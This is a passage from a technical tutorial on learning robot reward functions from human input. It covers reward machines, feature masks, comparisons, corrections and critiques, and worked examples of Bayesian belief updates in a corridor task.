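The learned machine is *policy-equivalent* to the true one, meaning both produce the same behaviour after every history, though their node names and rewards may differ. For example, a machine that gives 0.45 for taking the key, −0.05 for each further step with it and 0.5 for opening the door produces the same behaviour as the machine in the table. The two machines' rewards differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 0.5 for having the key. The learner can therefore discover that the person takes the key before going to the door, but not whether the person values having the key.

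Policy-equivalent machines may even differ in whether they give two outcomes separate nodes. In one of the tests by Shehab and colleagues, a robot had to stack blocks in a certain order without passing through a forbidden arrangement. Success gave 1 point per step forever, while failure gave a single reward of 0.2 and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, no action affected the reward, so the robot moved at random, and the learner merged success and failure into one node. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of about 100 for succeeding has the same effect on behaviour as 1 point per step forever, so the learned machine still leads the robot to avoid failure. However, its current node doesn't show whether the task succeeded.

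#### How much data it takes

With a finite set of demonstrations, the learner has to estimate the probabilities by counting. It treats two histories as different only if the difference in behaviour is unlikely to be chance. Suppose the person in the middle square goes the right way 90% of the time, both before and after taking the key. At a threshold of one in 1,000, this rule needs 26 recorded choices after each history. At 60%, it needs about 415. Some pairs will still be classified wrongly, so the solver looks for a machine that separates as many pairs as possible instead of requiring one that separates them all.

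The researchers used one million trajectories from a simulated robot arm that had to reach three coloured targets in order, and two machines remained possible, apart from differences in node names. The method also produced a two-node machine from only 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a maze, each 22 steps long. This machine was consistent with mice that first look for water and then explore or go home. However, the researchers had limited it to two nodes and given separate labels only to the water and the home position, so it could not have shown a third stage or a reaction to any other place.

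#### When the labels are unknown too

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the states are labelled, so the learner has to work out which squares count as the same kind of place. As before, histories longer than |S|u² steps can't rule out any more candidates. The learner still needs the exact probability of each action after each history, so the guarantee doesn't cover probabilities estimated from a limited number of demonstrations.

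Because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, the researchers added an active method. The learner starts with short histories and collects machines that fit them. It then looks for two longer histories that about half of these machines place in the same node and the rest place in different nodes. If the person would act differently after the two histories, the learner can discard the machines that place them in the same node. The table compares the two methods on a task where a robot patrols four rooms in a fixed order.

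| | All histories | Active method |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Number of histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs that the machine must separate | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for these pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

With its better setting, the active method identified the correct machine in 96.6% of trials. In another task, where the robot had to collect and deliver items while avoiding a danger zone, the method succeeded in every trial after extending the histories from 3 steps to 12. It could ask about as many as 250 pairs of histories at each length, and 2,250 in all. The simulated policy answered each question exactly, but a person would have to repeat each history many times to show how often they choose each action.

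### Telling purposes from bottlenecks and habits

Inferring subgoals saves the person the work of naming them, and it is the only option when nobody can ask the demonstrator, as with the mice. But the learner may wrongly infer that the person wants something they merely have to do or usually do.

Reward machines offer some protection against mistaking a bottleneck for a subgoal. If all of a commuter's routes to work cross the same bridge, a method that looks for frequently visited places may select the bridge as a subgoal. The smallest reward machine has no node for the bridge, because having crossed it doesn't change what the commuter does at any given place.

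Habits are harder to recognise, because they do change what the person does next. Suppose the person with the key always checks a letterbox first. They walk towards the letterbox before checking it and towards the key afterwards, so the machine needs an extra node. More recordings only strengthen the evidence for that node, and a robot that uses the machine will check the letterbox even in a house where the letterbox is three floors down. The counts in Rational Subgoals would also show that checking the letterbox comes before taking the key, whether or not that order is necessary.

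Naming subgoals can also take far less work than supplying enough data to infer them. The five people who wrote instructions for Okudo and Yamada's robot arm all named the same two subgoals, while the simulated arm with three targets used a million trajectories. When recordings already exist, the learner can infer a list of possible subgoals and ask the person to check it. In the letterbox example, the learner could ask whether the person would still go to the letterbox first if it were three floors down.

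## Asking the human what matters in the task

In the corridor, a person who says "only the goal matters" rules out R′, which also rewards reaching s₁. Such a statement limits the features that the reward can depend on, so the demonstrations only have to show how much each of those features matters.

### What irrelevant features cost

Suppose a robot arm is learning to carry coffee across a table. Its user cares about four things: how upright the mug is, how high it is above the table, and how far it is from a laptop and from people. An apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker are also on the table. If the learner includes the distance to each of these, it must estimate eight weights instead of four. Because total error grows in proportion to the number of features, the learner needs about twice as many demonstrations.

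Extra features also give the learner more accidental patterns to fit, like the red car that might happen to match the commuter's use of the ring road. If the mug is equally likely to pass each irrelevant object on either side, it has a 68% chance of passing at least one of the four on the same side in all three demonstrations.

A reward that contains such patterns can make a robot choose the wrong actions when it plans. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied rewards learned from comparisons between behaviours. When the state included irrelevant features, agents trained on the learned reward moved much further from the behaviour in the original data, where the reward is most reliable.

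### Teaching features before the reward

One solution is to teach the robot each feature separately. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) did this with *feature traces* in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. To teach closeness to the laptop, a person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the laptop no longer matters. The researchers assume that the feature gets weaker at every step, so a trace of 31 states provides 31 × 30/2 = 465 ordered pairs of states. A neural network learns to reproduce these orderings. Training also encourages the network to give all traces the same starting value and the same ending value.

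The reward is then a weighted sum of the learned features, and a few demonstrations are enough to fit the weights. For a reward with three features, an expert gave ten traces per feature and three demonstrations, or about 1,120 recorded states. A neural network that learned the reward directly from the robot's raw state was trained on 30 demonstrations, or about 1,920 states. Feature teaching came closer to the true reward when the reward had two or three features, but had little advantage when it depended only on height.

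Twelve people with no experience of the method also taught features, using a mouse in a simulator. When the robot was missing only one feature, their traces led to a better reward than an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. When they taught all the features, their traces had no reliable advantage.

A feature trace can be ambiguous too. If the laptop never moves, the person might be teaching the robot about the laptop or about that part of the table. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) tested such a case, and none of the models could learn from the robot's movements alone that the feature concerned the laptop. The paper also tested traces in which the person changes the scene instead of moving the robot. In a simpler test, only a network designed to represent relations between objects learned a consistent feature from both kinds of trace.

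People may also care about something they can't easily isolate, such as comfort. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three movements at a time and asked which two were most similar. They then trained a network to represent each movement as a list of numbers, with similar lists for movements people considered similar. The questions are about what people notice, not what they prefer, so people with different preferences can help train the same features. In a study with ten participants, features trained on nine people's answers worked about as well for the tenth person. But each participant answered 100 questions, and some found it hard to choose when the movements differed in more than one way.

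### Masked IRL, step by step

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use an ordinary instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", to find out what matters. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers:

- three for the position of the robot's hand and nine for its rotation
- three each for the positions of the person and the laptop
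- one for the height of the table.

A single neural network learns the rewards for many different preferences. It takes the state and the instruction as input and returns a reward. The instruction determines a multiplier and an offset for each of the 19 numbers before the rest of the network processes them. Earlier methods used language only in this way, which leaves the network free to use all 19 numbers for any instruction. Masked IRL adds three steps:

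1. *Clarify the instruction.* If the person says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person's path is higher above the table than the shortest path, the model might return "Stay away from the table". If the demonstration fits two interpretations, it returns both, and each becomes a training example.
2. *Make a mask.* A language model marks each of the 19 components as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and marks the other 13 components as irrelevant.
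3. *Fit the reward.* The program trains the network to make the demonstrations probable, with a penalty if the reward depends on components that the mask marks as irrelevant.

The network's parameters θ minimise

J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ L_mask(θ)

The first term is the usual maximum entropy loss:

L_IRL(θ) = −Σ log p(τ | ℓ, θ), where p(τ | ℓ, θ) = exp(R_θ(τ | ℓ)) / Z

Here τ is a demonstration, ℓ is its instruction and R_θ(τ | ℓ) is the total reward along the demonstration. Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the program estimates it from a sample of trajectories.

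The second term is the masking loss:

L_mask(θ) = average of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r_θ(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r_θ(s | ℓ)|

- The average is over demonstrations with their instructions and masks. The sums are over the states s in a demonstration and the components j of each state.
- mⱼ is the mask's value for component j. The factor 1 − mⱼ is 0 for relevant components, so the penalty applies only to irrelevant ones.
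- s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j alone.
- The absolute difference is the amount by which this change alters the reward of the state, r_θ.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hwang and colleagues used 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

Changing one component at a time also separates components that always vary together in the demonstrations. If the person always stands next to the laptop, the recordings can't show which of the two the demonstrator is avoiding. The program can still change the person's recorded position without changing the laptop's, and penalise the reward function if its output changes.

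If the reward is, for example, a weighted sum of the components, adding a random number between 0 and 1 to one component changes the reward by an average of half the absolute value of that component's weight. The masking loss for each state is then half the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the irrelevant components, and the relevant weights incur no penalty. When two rewards make the demonstrations equally probable, training therefore favours the one that depends less on irrelevant components.

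### How much data the masks saved

In simulation, the preferences concerned five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature could be sought, avoided or irrelevant. Excluding the case where all five are irrelevant leaves 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. A program generated the demonstrations by randomly altering shortest paths. The main measure was how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two new trajectories.

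Hwang and colleagues report that Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. The language-only method needed 4.7 times as much data on average to perform as well, although the paper's abstract gives 4.7 as the maximum. Masked IRL needs less data because it rules out rewards that depend on irrelevant components. This doesn't make planning easier, since the robot still has to search among the same movements.

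Another experiment used vague instructions, such as "Stay close" without an object or "Table" without an action. These concerned only six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The language model clarified the instruction correctly 76.4% of the time. The table shows how accurate the masks were. *Precision* is the share of components marked relevant that really were, *recall* is the share of relevant components that the mask kept, and F1 combines the two.

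| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

With vague instructions, nearly half the components in the mask were unnecessary. Clarifying the instructions removed many of them, but also removed a few relevant ones. On preferences that were not in the training data, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than the language-only method with vague ones. This difference reflects both masking and clarification. The researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so a typical round might do worse.

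Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path can't clarify every instruction. If the shortest path already runs close to the laptop, a person who wants the mug near the laptop has no reason to depart from it, so the language model has no difference to explain. If the person lifts the mug to avoid a cable missing from the recorded state, the model may infer that they want to avoid the table.

For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, two for each of 50 preferences in each of 12 arrangements of the objects. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose among recorded test trajectories for new preferences. The average regret was 44.8% lower than with the language-only method when a language model made the masks, and 59.4% lower when the masks were correct, so more accurate masks could improve the results further. The experts followed assigned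 preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when ordinary users choose their own goals and words. Choosing from recorded movements is also easier than free planning, where a robot can find unusual movements that exploit errors in the reward.

### Why deleting masked components did worse

A simpler method is to set the irrelevant components to zero before they reach the network. In simulation, when the masks were correct, this worked better than using language alone. With masks from a language model, it performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

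Suppose someone asks the robot to keep the mug close to the table, but the mask wrongly marks the hand's height as irrelevant. Deletion sets the height to zero in every state. Two movements that differ only in height then receive the same reward, so no number of demonstrations can teach the robot what the person wants.

The masking loss leaves the height in the input, so the reward can still depend on height if this raises the probability of the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty. Demonstrations can therefore correct a wrong mask. When the reward is a weighted sum, the weight on height moves away from zero once the gap between the demonstrator's average height and the learner's exceeds a threshold set by λ. The network can also learn about height from other instructions whose masks were right.

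### When the person forgets to mention something

A mask can cause a similar problem when it matches the instruction but the instruction is incomplete. Suppose someone says "Stay away from the laptop" but also wants the robot to keep hot coffee away from their face. The mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, and the penalty trains the reward function not to depend on it. The robot may seem to work well until someone leans over the table and it carries the coffee too close to their face.

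If the person avoided their own face while demonstrating, the demonstrated paths will be further from it than the robot's own plans, which is evidence of the omission. The penalty can prevent training from closing this gap. An engineer can check every component marked as irrelevant for such gaps, remove the penalty where a gap is too large to be chance, and fit the reward again. If new demonstrations are more probable under the refitted reward, the component probably mattered.

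The evidence may be missing if the person also forgot about their face while demonstrating. Merker and colleagues, whose robot told people which objective it was uncertain about, describe this problem with the model

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ cᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i over the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the feature matters to the person, and cᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product cᵢθᵢ, which is zero if the person doesn't care about the feature or if they care but paid no attention to it.

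Their robot therefore measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature within a narrow range when they are attending to it, so a wide range suggests that they either neglected it or don't care about it. The robot judges whether the range is too wide by comparing the variance with that of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't try to control the feature. A language model first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary, such as the distance to the fork. The robot then asks for new demonstrations that take the uncertain feature into account.

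The robot also has to interpret these new demonstrations correctly. In the study with 12 people, naming the uncertain objective improved the reward only when the program treated the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that objective. When it treated them as equally informative about every feature, they made the reward worse by 0.017, about as much as unguided demonstrations did. People who concentrate on one feature may neglect the others, and a program that doesn't account for this will wrongly infer that they don't care about those features.

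*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this diagnosis to set the robot's beliefs before it asks the person to compare movements. For features that the person taught well, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. For neglected features, it discards what it learned and assumes nothing about their weights. For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight near zero.

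In simulation, these starting beliefs improved the robot's score after five questions by 13.0% on average, compared with using the demonstrations as they were. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Moving only the irrelevant weights towards zero helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about features that did matter.

If the robot misdiagnoses a well-taught feature as neglected, it loses useful evidence until the person's answers replace that evidence. The mistake may last longer when the robot wrongly treats an important feature as irrelevant, because it asks about features it is unsure of and will rarely ask about one it has confidently dismissed.

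None of these checks can find a feature that is missing from the robot's list, but Bobu and colleagues describe a warning sign. Suppose a person pushes the arm sideways to keep it away from a candle, but the robot only tracks height and distance to the laptop. A much gentler push could have produced the same change in those two features, so the person's effort seems wasteful. The robot then estimates a high temperature, meaning that its features explain the person's behaviour poorly. It asks the person to teach it a new feature instead of changing its existing weights.

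### Assuming that few things matter

A learner can also assume that the reward is simple without asking anyone. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards that change during a task. For example, an animal might explore, then look for water, and then go home. If the animal is noisily rational with β = 1, its policy πₜ at each time step t determines the reward only up to

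rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + νₜ(s) − γ × (average of νₜ₊₁(s′))

where νₜ can be any function of the state, except that it must be zero at the end. This is potential shaping with a potential that can change over time, so there are many more rewards to choose from than when the reward is constant. Shehab and colleagues propose two ways to choose:

- *Fewest changes.* Starting from the end of the task, the program finds the longest period that one constant reward can explain. It then starts a new period and works backwards to the beginning. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.
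- *Fewest features.* The program arranges the rewards in a matrix with one column per time step. The smallest number of features that can produce these rewards is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the program minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem and tends to give a low rank.

They tested the first method on a 5 × 5 grid, where the reward changed five times in 50 steps. The program found all five changes when it was given the exact policy, but it needed a very large number of trajectories when it worked from recordings instead.

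| Trajectories | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With too little data, the program found a reward simpler than the true one, as expected from a method that favors simple rewards. A short list of changes or features may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than a simple preference.

The second method transferred well when the researchers gave it the exact policy. To test transfer, they added walls to the grid and measured the average log-probability of optimal behaviour under each learned reward. The result was −1.252 for the fewest-features method, close to the best possible −1.250, and −1.324 for maximum entropy IRL with a constant reward, even though that method received the true features.

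The masking loss also favours simple rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum, the loss penalises the size of weights in the same way as a common method for finding sparse solutions, but only for components that the instruction makes irrelevant. Shehab and colleagues assume that there are few features without knowing which ones. Their program could replace "home" and "water" with two different mixtures of them and produce the same rewards, so the researchers had to align the learned features with the true ones before comparing them.

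A learner can favor simple explanations without any effort from the person, but this doesn't help it choose between equally simple ones. If a lamp always stands beside the laptop, avoiding the lamp and avoiding the laptop both explain the demonstrations with one feature. If the person says "Stay away from the laptop," the learner knows which feature to use without anyone having to move the lamp.

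## Adding comparisons, corrections and critiques

A learner told "Stay away from the laptop" knows which feature matters, but not how long a detour the person would accept to avoid it. The person could show this with more demonstrations. They could also react to what the robot does, by choosing between two of its trajectories, pushing it off its path, or marking which parts of a trajectory were good.

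### What each reaction shows

In a *comparison*, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks the better one. For example, one might be short and pass 10 cm from the laptop, while the other is longer and passes 30 cm away. If the answer is reliable, the chosen trajectory has at least as much total reward as the other, but both could still be bad.

In a *correction*, the person pushes the arm while it is moving. The push changes the arm's position at one moment, so the learner has to work out which full trajectory the person wanted. One method keeps the start and end of the path fixed and bends the rest smoothly through the new position. The learner can then infer that the bent path is at least as good as the paths that other pushes, or no push, would have produced.

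In a *critique*, the person watches a trajectory and divides it into good and bad segments. In a good segment, every action was the best one available in its state. In a bad segment, some other action would have been better at each step, but the person doesn't say which.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human input as noisy choices from a set of options. The person chooses an option c from a set C, and a *grounding function* ψ translates each option into a robot trajectory. The probability of the choice is

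P(c | R) = exp(R(ψ(c))/β) / Σ exp(R(ψ(c′))/β)

where the sum is over every option c′ in C, R(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the trajectory, and β is the temperature. The table lists the options that a learner can assume for each kind of input. Critiques are not among Jeon and colleagues' examples, but they fit the same pattern.

| Input | What the learner assumes the person chose from |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | every trajectory they could have shown |
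| Comparison | the two trajectories on the screen |
| Correction | every push they could have made |
| Critique of one step | the actions available in that state |
| Switching the robot off | stopping it or letting it continue |

For a comparison, the options are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged. ψ translates switching the robot off into a trajectory in which the robot stays where it stopped for the rest of the task. Praise and criticism are harder to translate, because people judge a robot against their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore translate praise into what the robot did and criticism into what the person had expected it to do.

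If the inputs are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply their probabilities. Five demonstrations, a push and two comparisons then form a single likelihood, so nobody has to decide by hand how many comparisons are worth one demonstration. Each kind of input can have its own β, but someone still has to set or estimate it.

In a case study, Jeon and colleagues combined three inputs to teach a simulated arm how to trade off efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. The designer first wrote by hand a reward that worked in two training environments. Many of the 1,371 candidate rewards would have produced the same behaviour there, but some of these failed in two other environments. One improved trajectory and one comparison then narrowed the candidates to those that produced the right trajectory in all four environments.

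### One comparison in the corridor

Suppose the learner considers R and R′ equally probable and asks whether the person would rather take the door or go through s₁. The door is worth 1 under R and 0.5 under R′, while going through s₁ is worth 0.9 under both. With β = 0.2, a person with reward R answers "the door" with probability

e^(1/0.2) / (e^(1/0.2) + e^(0.9/0.2)) ≈ 0.62

The same calculation for R′ gives 0.12. If the person says "the door", the learner's belief in R rises from 0.50 to 0.62/(0.62 + 0.12) ≈ 0.84.

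| Answer | Probability under R | Probability under R′ | Belief in R afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The way through s₁ | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Demonstrations in the old corridor would leave the belief at 0.50, however many the person gave.

A comparison could even separate R from R′ without a door. The learner could ask whether the person would rather walk to the goal from s₁ or from s₀. Starting at s₁ is worth 1 under R and 0.5 under R′, and starting at s₀ is worth 0.9 under both, so the probabilities are the same as in the table. A demonstration can't provide this evidence, because it only shows what the person prefers among trajectories from the same starting point.

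### Choosing a question that the person can answer

A comparison can provide at most one *bit* of information, which is what a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question provides when both answers were equally likely beforehand, so the learner should choose its questions carefully. An earlier method, *volume removal*, looks for the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the candidate rewards, measured before the learner rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that asking the person to compare two identical trajectories is optimal by this measure. Each answer has probability one half under every reward, so either answer removes half of the total probability but tells the learner nothing.

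Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest *information gain*:

(learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's average uncertainty about the answer)

The second term is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the learner knew the reward. For the door question, the two terms are 0.95 and 0.74 bits, so the gain is 0.21 bits. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. A learner using volume removal would choose the identical trajectories, because their expected removal is 0.50, compared with 0.47 for the door question.

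Information gain also favours questions that people find easier. If every merging speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour is equally likely to be the one a person prefers, asking them to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would divide the candidates in half, but they couldn't tell the two apart. In user studies with a driving simulator and a simulated throwing robot (15 participants) and a real robot arm (12 participants), people answered 15 questions from each method in mixed order. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

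The learner can also stop when no question would provide enough information to justify the person's time. Suppose a question must provide more than 0.15 bits to be worth asking. The door question is worth asking once. After the answer "the door", asking it again would provide only about 0.11 bits, so the learner should stop. Even that estimate is too high, because the model treats the second answer as independent of the first, while a real person would probably repeat it.

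### Starting with demonstrations

Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model, a learner gets at least as much information by collecting demonstrations before comparisons as by doing the reverse. They assume that timing doesn't change the demonstrations a person gives. Collecting demonstrations first lets the learner use them to choose better comparison questions.

The approach comes from *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019). In simulations, the system learned the reward as accurately from one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons as it did from comparisons alone, which took 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 with a robot arm. Using three demonstrations instead of one improved the results for driving and lunar landing but worsened them for the robot arm, where good demonstrations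 were harder to produce.

They then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two methods, one with five demonstrations and the other with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated person would teach the reward about equally well with either method. The participants judged that the robot did the task better with the second method (p = 0.02), probably because many of them struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. The robot that learned only from demonstrations often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. In a test with the obstacle closer, it sometimes didn't try to reach the goal.

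Jeon and colleagues let the learner choose whether to request a demonstration or a comparison. They used eight grids of 25 × 25 squares, half of them for testing, and averaged results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, but comparisons became better once the learner had a rough estimate of the reward.

Adding comparisons can also make a learned reward worse. Ogurlu (2024), in *Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural-network reward on 20 or 60 imperfect demonstrations of balancing a pole on a cart, and then on 100 or 300 comparisons. The demonstrator averaged 474 points per attempt, but a program trained on the final reward averaged about 160, less than without the comparisons. This may be because the network learned from the two kinds of input in turn rather than together, so the second stage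 could overwrite what it learned in the first. This bachelor's thesis used only four random seeds, so it is weak evidence about comparisons in general.

### Choosing where a demonstration starts

A learner that can't change the environment can still choose the state from which the person starts the next demonstration. One earlier method picks the states where the person's next actions are hardest to predict. This can fail for the same reason as volume removal. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested the method in a grid with a jail that nobody can leave. Every action in the jail is equally good, so the person's choice there is always unpredictable, and the method kept choosing the jail as the starting point indefinitely.

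The paper's own method, PAC-EIG, requests demonstrations where they would provide the most information about whether the learner's current policy makes a serious mistake. A variant requests them where they would provide the most information about the reward itself. In the grid with the jail, both found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

The two goals can lead to different questions. If the learner already avoids lava, a demonstration beside the lava might refine its estimate of how bad lava is without changing any decision. In 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting points, the best method was a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the policy often visits. Its regret reached zero within 50 questions, each about a single action. In 8 × 8 grids where the task could start anywhere, an older method that selects states with a high risk of large losses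 did about as well.

PAC-EIG also has a guarantee for noisy demonstrators, an upper bound on the expected number of questions needed before the learner can be at least 1 − δ confident that its policy loses less than ε. The bound grows with the square of the number of states and roughly the seventh power of the number of actions, so it proves that the method eventually succeeds but isn't useful for planning a teaching session.

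### Learning from good and bad segments

*Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) lets the learner choose which trajectory the person will critique. The learner samples from its current distribution over reward functions, plans a trajectory for each sample, and shows the person the one estimated to be most informative. Planning each trajectory for a single reward function keeps the trajectory from wandering back and forth, which would make it hard to judge.

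The learner sets the probability of a "good" label to p, the usual noisy-choice probability that the person would have taken the action, and the probability of a "bad" label to 1 − p. This formula fits poorly when two actions are tied for best. Each then has p = 0.5, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being marked bad, although the instructions were to mark every optimal action as good. A reliable "bad" label should rule out any reward that makes the action tied for best, but here it only halves that reward's probability relative to one that makes the action clearly bad.

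Cui and Niekum varied the number of features and tested the method in 100 random 8 × 8 grids for each number. In each round, the learner showed a person a trajectory of up to eight steps to critique. They compared this with a method in which the person gives the right action in the eight states where the person's choice is most uncertain. The learner learned less from critiques at first, but nearly as much after 12 rounds.

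Critiques did better when the researchers compared methods by effort instead of by number of rounds. They counted each cut in a trajectory as the same effort as demonstrating one action, and dividing an eight-step trajectory took two cuts on average. In grids with 48 features, critiques gave the lowest loss for the same effort. This measure leaves out the time spent watching the trajectory, and a program supplied the labels. Choosing each trajectory also takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to solve many planning problems for every step it considers.

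### Combining several kinds of input

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fitted a single reward function to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Each kind of feedback left different parts of the reward uncertain. In a small grid, demonstrations gave precise rewards along the expert's path but little information elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led to rewards that were too high for squares on the way to the goal. Ratings identified the goal, while stops mainly showed which areas to avoid.

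The combination scored best or nearly best in four of six tasks, but it usually had more data than any single kind of input. When Baur and colleagues gave every method the same total number of inputs, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the continuous tasks. In the grid tasks, using one informative kind for all the inputs was often better.

They also tested what happens if the learner misjudges how noisy or strict the person is. In two of the grids, the combination kept at least 90% of its score when the error was about comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it was about demonstrations. A demonstration contains many actions, so a learner that assumes too low a temperature probably becomes overconfident about all of them. Programs simulated all the human input, so real people could make mistakes that these tests did not include.

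The best kind of input also depends on how much of it the person can give. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops in a small grid. With five inputs of one kind, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions. With unlimited inputs from a perfectly reliable person, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two with different starting points.

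Comparisons lose this advantage if the learner picks the trajectories badly. In grids with lava, the learner learned more from a simulated person stopping the robot than from comparisons between randomly chosen trajectories. The person usually stopped the robot just before it entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

### Information for the person's time

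A demonstration takes longer than a comparison but can provide more than one bit. For example, a person's reliable choice among 16 equally probable routes provides 4 bits. But those bits may be about something the learner has already inferred, or about differences that don't affect its next decision.

| Input | Evidence about the person's time | Most information it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 3.5 minutes per usable recording for Sun and colleagues' operator | more than one bit, depending on the number of possible trajectories |
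| Comparison | time to watch two trajectories, plus about 45 seconds of waiting in Palan and colleagues' study | 1 bit |
| Critique of eight steps | time to watch one trajectory and make about two cuts | 8 bits |
| Correction | one push while the robot works | depends on how many different pushes are possible |

If a person took 30 seconds to watch and answer each comparison, with no wait, they could answer seven in the time Sun and colleagues' operator needed for one usable demonstration. Seven perfect answers would be enough to pick out one of 128 equally probable rewards. With noisy answers like those in the corridor, the learner would need many more.

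The time people spend waiting for questions can also matter. In Palan and colleagues' study, computing 15 questions took about 11 minutes, and several participants complained about the delay. Participants did not rate the method with comparisons as significantly easier than giving five demonstrations.

### When the person had other options in mind

Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may be wrong about a person's options when it can't observe them. If the person hasn't noticed the door in the corridor, a single walk through s₁ lowers the learner's belief in R from 0.50 to 0.30, and ten walks lower it to about 0.0002. If the learner had used the right set of options, its belief would have stayed at 0.50.

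A comparison avoids this mistake by showing both routes, but someone who sees no difference between them may still have to pick one. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, adding the answer "About equal" reduced the number of wrong answers.

To learn from a correction, the learner has to guess how far the person could have pushed. Suppose someone pushes the mug from 10 cm to 20 cm away from the laptop. If they could have pushed it any distance, the learner may conclude that 20 cm is about right. If the robot's arm was too stiff to move further, the push shows only that 20 cm is better than 10 cm, and the person might have wanted 40 cm.

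The person might also move the laptop instead of the arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* points out that earlier correction methods assume people move the robot. A learner that considers only pushes would infer from the untouched arm that the person was happy with its path, even though they had just moved the laptop out of the way.

A person may also choose which kind of input to give. Jeon and colleagues suggest that if a person switches the robot off when they could have pushed its arm to correct it, the learner may infer that stopping was better than any correction. But that inference is wrong if nobody told the person that they could push the arm, so the learner should first make sure that the person knew about both options.

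## Testing the learned reward and acting while it is uncertain

Before a robot acts on a learned reward, someone should check that it is correct. The table lists four tests, from weakest to strongest, and shows how each evaluates two reward functions for the corridor. R rewards only reaching the goal, and R′ also rewards reaching s₁.

| Test | What it requires | Result for R and R′ |
|---|---|---|
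| Predicting new demonstrations | demonstrations kept out of the training data | identical |
| Performance in the training environment | a planner and someone to judge the behaviour | identical |
| Distance between reward functions | the true reward, or a good substitute | 0 in the old corridor, more than 0 with the door |
| Regret in new environments | other environments, a planner and a judge | a learner with the wrong one chooses wrongly at the door |

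### Two tests that both rewards pass

If the learned reward predicts new demonstrations well, that rules out accidental patterns, like the red car that might coincide with the commuter's use of the ring road. But this test can't distinguish R from R′, because both fit every trip through the old corridor equally well.

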